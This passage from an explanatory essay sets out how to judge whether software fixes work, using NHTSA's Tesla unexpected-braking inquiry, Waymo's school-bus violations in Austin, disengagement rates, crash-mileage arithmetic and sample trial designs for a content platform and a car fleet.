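| The update changed nothing, and most owners gave up reporting | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |

The reports alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. Owners may stop reporting a fault because earlier reports achieved nothing, they have got used to it, or they no longer use the feature. News coverage can increase the number of reports even when the software has not changed.

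A sound check has four parts. The operator defines the fault precisely enough that two people would agree from the same record whether it occurred. It counts faults without relying on reports. It compares users who got the change with similar users who did not, over the same period, so that weather and publicity affect both groups. It also keeps counting after the count falls, because the fault may return.

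### Unexpected braking in Teslas

American car owners can report a suspected fault to NHTSA by filling in a Vehicle Owner Questionnaire. Agency staff look for patterns in these complaints and decide whether to investigate. The number of complaints they act on varies widely. In autumn 2026, NHTSA opened one inquiry after five owners complained about frozen rear-view camera images in Ford pickups (Ford had reported more cases itself), and another after 701 complaints about Honda and Acura engines that failed to restart.

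In November 2021, NHTSA began receiving more complaints from owners of new Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars that braked with nothing in the way while adaptive cruise control was on. The agency's closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), reports 99 complaints by the end of the year and 314 by 16 February 2022, when the agency opened an inquiry. The inquiry eventually covered about 695,000 cars. RTTNews' *NHTSA To Evaluate About 416,000 Tesla Vehicles Over Unexpected Braking* reported 416,000 cars and 354 complaints at the opening. Tesla was still building 2022 models then, which probably explains why the car totals differ, but not why the complaint totals do.

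Owners typically described losing 10 to 20 mph at motorway speed within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. These descriptions range from gentle slowing to nearly an emergency stop. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA identified no collisions.

In February and March 2022, Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem. Complaints eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without any action by the manufacturer.

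The timing of the complaints gives little evidence that the updates worked. If the yearly figures count the same kind of complaint, about 800 of the 1,182 complaints NHTSA lists arrived between the opening of the inquiry and the end of 2023, and both updates were out within the first six weeks of that period. These complaints do not show that the updates failed either. NHTSA observed that complaints coincided with publicity, including news coverage and the opening of the inquiry, and an owner who read about the inquiry may have reported something that happened months earlier. Determining whether the updates worked would require the date of each braking event and the software version in the car, and the closing document gives neither.

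The later decline, a 58% drop in complaints between 2024 and 2025, is also hard to attribute to the two updates, which Tesla had released long before. Later software may have helped. But by then some owners had presumably sold their cars or stopped using cruise control, and others may have seen little point in writing to an agency that had been investigating for three years.

The closing document gives counts but no rates. The 1,182 complaints to NHTSA amount to 1.7 for every 1,000 cars. Tesla held 25,731 reports, or 37 for every 1,000 cars, so an analyst who saw only the complaints to NHTSA would have missed most of what owners were reporting. Neither figure measures how often the cars braked unexpectedly, which would require knowing how far they drove with the system on. NHTSA asked Tesla for data in May 2022 and for an update two years later, in *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024),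 but the closing document has no before-and-after comparison.

Tesla may have been able to make that comparison without relying on complaints. Since drivers usually pressed the accelerator, the company could have searched its cars' logs for moments when a car slowed sharply with nothing detected ahead and the driver then overrode it. It may also have been able to compare cars with and without radar on the same roads in the same month, since some of the patterns in its data matched its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

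NHTSA closed the inquiry mainly because it judged the reported fault to be of low severity. The cars stayed in their lanes, and the agency judged that the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. It added that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect exists. NHTSA closed another Tesla inquiry on similar grounds after six software updates, saying the incidents were few and minor.

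This is a reasonable way to decide where to send investigators. If none of about 25,900 separate reports involved a collision, the true collision rate among reported events is probably below 1 in 8,600. That estimate assumes owners report crashes at least as readily as scares, but a driver who is hit from behind may blame the other driver and not report the crash.

The document also gives no figures on failures to brake in time. A simple way to prevent needless braking is to make the software wait for stronger evidence before it brakes, but the car may then respond later to a real obstacle. Complaints about unexpected braking would fall even though the car might have become more dangerous.

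### School buses in Austin

A driverless taxi has no driver to notice its mistakes and fill in a questionnaire. NHTSA cited media reports as the reason for opening an inquiry on 17 October 2025 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). A Waymo in Georgia had driven past a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, the signal for other traffic to stop while children get on or off.

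The news led the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) to review footage from its bus cameras, and it found 20 such violations by Waymos since August. The district's bus drivers had not reported any of them, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. If the district had relied on its drivers' reports, it would have concluded there was no problem.

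Waymo traced the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which it deployed widely in mid-September. The company explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars are designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, so it sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November.

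In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD's lawyers counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo had assured them in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. They described a Waymo that drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. They demanded that Waymo stop operating during the hours when children travel to and from school. Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed the fix had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

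The five November violations are weak evidence that the fix failed. The last of the 19 occurred on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and some cars did not get the new software until the 17th. A violation on 1 December is stronger evidence, because by then every affected car had had the update for two weeks. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* quotes the district's conclusion that the changes had not resolved the issue. Waymo decided on a recall the next day and filed it on 10 December, but the recall consisted of the update it had already installed. Four more violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, brought the total to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

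Violations continued after the fix, but there were too few to show how much it helped. The district recorded about 1.5 violations a week before mid-November and five in the eight weeks after the fix. If holidays closed the schools for three of those weeks, the later rate was one per school week. Without any improvement, five school weeks would have produced 7.5 violations on average. Even then, there would have been about a one in four chance of seeing five or fewer.

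### The same violation with a different cause

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport incidents, describes a case from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus, as the fix was meant to make it do. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

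An operator should judge a fix by the outcome, here the number of times a car passes a stopped bus, and use causes to decide what to repair next. An engineer who counts failures by cause could say that the original fault had not returned, because the agent had now made the mistake, but both failures are equally dangerous to a child crossing the road.

The definition also affects the totals. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. Austin had recorded 19 violations by mid-November, and Atlanta's schools had reported six, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Atlanta's count starts in May, months before the release that Waymo blames, so some of those six may have had another cause.

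Waymo's comparison with human drivers should use the share of encounters in which a vehicle that should have stopped for a school bus drove past, rather than any of these counts. Five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January, so human drivers break this law too. The district's police pointed out that about 98% of the people cited in the first semester did not get a second citation, whereas Waymo got many. This comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its software drives a whole fleet and meets far more buses than any one person does. The district could estimate the rate for both groups by reviewing a random sample of bus stops and counting the vehicles that waited as well as those that did not.

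On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall's remedy works. It had found that most of the reported incidents happened after the fix was complete. The agency published no count, and the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it, so the fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents. For example, if there were 25 incidents in the 13 school weeks before the fix and 30 in the 30 school weeks after it, most incidents would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by almost half.

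Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is good evidence of improvement if the period covers about 20 school weeks and Austin's cameras and Waymo's routes have stayed the same. If the true rate were above 0.15 violations a week, a tenth of the original rate, there would be less than a 5% chance of 20 weeks without a violation. But a citation requires a camera on the bus and an authority that acts on the footage, so NHTSA will need Waymo's own records of its encounters with buses. The real improvement seems to have come months after the update that Waymo first presented as the remedy.

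### Disengagements per mile

Companies that test automated cars also count disengagements per mile. California's DMV collected these figures for years, and many researchers have used them to judge how good the software is. The figures depend on how readily the test driver intervenes as well as on how often the software goes wrong, so they have the same weakness as the number of complaints, though they look more objective.

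A disengagement rate gives every disengagement the same weight, whatever its cause. For *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (2026), Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues drove a converted Volkswagen van with open-source software for 236 km on a suburban route and recorded 30 disengagements, or 0.127 per km. An expert reviewed the logs of each one. In six cases, the safety driver had been over-cautious and the software had been driving safely and legally. In five, the van had stopped safely but needed a remote operator's help to continue. In two, the connection between the software and the van failed while the software was steering, and the van nearly left the road.

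A company could therefore improve its rate by hiring bolder test drivers or telling them to wait longer before they step in, which would make testing more dangerous. The rate would also improve if the drivers came to trust the software, even if the software hadn't changed.

Easier routes also lower the disengagement rate without any change to the software, just as a Level 2 system looks safer if owners use it mostly on motorways. If a car disengages once every 100 miles in cities and once every 1,000 miles on motorways, cutting the city share of its test miles from half to a tenth lowers the rate by 65%.

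Definitions of a disengagement also differ. Seegert and colleagues cite criticism that California's definition is ambiguous and that companies report inconsistently. Published rates based on the state's data range from 0.0002 to 3 disengagements per mile, a 15,000-fold difference that probably reflects roads and reporting habits as well as software. Even under one definition, small tests are weak evidence. If a new version of the van's software disengaged 20 times instead of 30 over the same distance, the difference could easily be chance.

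In April 2025, California's DMV proposed replacing the annual disengagement report with reports on specific events, including failures of the driving system, immobilised cars and hard braking. It adopted the rules a year later. Sensors can measure hard braking in the same way in every car, regardless of how nervous the test driver is. But hard braking is sometimes the right response, and the count leaves out cases where a car should have braked but didn't, such as when it fails to brake for a child.

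### Why crash evidence needs so many miles

Crashes matter more than disengagements, and people argue less about whether they happened, but the worst crashes are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers.

A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet, which drove about 2 million miles a week in late 2025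 according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, would take more than two and a half years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Strictly speaking, the evidence applies only to the software that drove those miles. Waymo's August release introduced the school-bus fault, and its November release was supposed to remove it. A company that updates its cars every few weeks will never drive 275 million miles on one version.

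Showing that an update reduced deaths takes even more driving. If one group of cars is updated and an equal group is not, each group must drive enough miles to produce about 47 events at the old rate to detect a halving of that rate, or about 353 to detect a cut of one fifth. These figures give an 80% chance of detecting the reduction and a 5% risk of a false alarm if the update changed nothing. The same arithmetic applies to content platforms. The table uses invented rates for platforms and unexpected braking, and Kalra and Paddock's rates for injuries and deaths.

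| Event | Old rate | Needed in each group to detect a halving | Needed in each group to detect a 20% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of a violating post | 1 per 1,000 views | 47,000 views | 353,000 views |
| Unexpected braking | 1 per 10,000 miles | 470,000 miles | 3.5 million miles |
| Reported injury | 77 per 100 million miles | 61 million miles | 460 million miles |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 4.3 billion miles | 32 billion miles |

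Most operators will therefore have to judge individual updates by frequent events and compare crashes only across many versions combined. The events they choose have to be closely related to the harm, so unexpected braking is a better measure for a single update than disengagements.

### A trial on a content platform

Suppose users have complained that threats written in code words stay online, and the platform has retrained its detection software to catch them. To check whether the retraining worked, the platform first writes down what counts as such a threat and has pairs of moderators label the same few hundred posts. If the moderators often disagree, the definition is too vague to use in a test.

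The platform then assigns each new post at random to the old software or the new. It should assign posts rather than readers, because a removed post disappears for everyone, so readers assigned to the old software would also benefit from the new software's removals. After a few weeks, the platform draws a random sample of views from each group of posts, and moderators label the posts without knowing which software handled them. Meta estimates prevalence in a similar way, but its 2025 figures had no comparison group.

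If 1 view in 1,000 is of a threat, the platform needs to sample about 47,000 views from each group to detect a halving of that rate. At 30 seconds a view, that takes moderators about 390 hours per group. The sample will actually need to be larger, because many of the sampled views can be of one popular threat, and repeated views of the same post add little information.

The moderators should also label a sample of the posts that each version removed, to check whether the new software catches more threats only by removing more jokes. The platform can look up which threats in the sample users had reported and calculate the share reported in each group, which the first table in this section lacks. If that share later drops, the platform will know that a fall in reports may not be an improvement.

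The trial leaves some threats online that the new software would have removed. When the harm is severe, the platform can instead run both versions on every post and act on whatever either one finds. The platform then learns which version catches more threats, but it cannot measure how much the new one reduces exposure to them.

### A trial on a fleet of cars

A manufacturer that wants to fix unexpected braking could define it as slowing by at least 10 mph within three seconds, with cruise control on and no reason in the camera footage for a careful driver to slow down. The cars would log every slowdown of that size, whether or not the owner complained, and reviewers would judge the footage without knowing which software version the car was running.

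The manufacturer would send the update to 1,000 randomly chosen cars and make another 1,000 wait a month. If each car covers 500 miles a month with cruise control on, each group drives 500,000 miles, slightly more than the table lists for detecting a halving. The manufacturer should also compare how much the two groups use cruise control, since drivers who trust the update may use cruise control on harder roads.

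Reviewers also need to look for braking that came too late or not at all, including cases where the driver had to brake because the software didn't. These cases should be much rarer than needless braking, so the manufacturer would need many more cars in the trial to detect an increase. With hundreds of thousands on the road, it can run a larger trial. Simulated scenes can catch some of these errors beforehand, but the trial is still necessary.

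Logging has to continue through later releases after the whole fleet has the update. Waymo's cars began to pass school buses after a change to how they predicted other road users' behaviour, and its freeway fault came back within months of a recall in 2026. A manufacturer can turn every confirmed fault into a test that each new release has to pass.

A dangerous fault may be too urgent to wait a month, but updating the cars gradually in random order still allows a comparison between updated cars and the rest. Waymo took 12 days to update its fleet in November 2025. At 1.5 violations a week, there would have been only two or three in Austin in that time, far too few for a comparison. Waymo could have counted something more common, such as every time a car started to move while a bus's stop arm was still out, even if it stopped again before passing.
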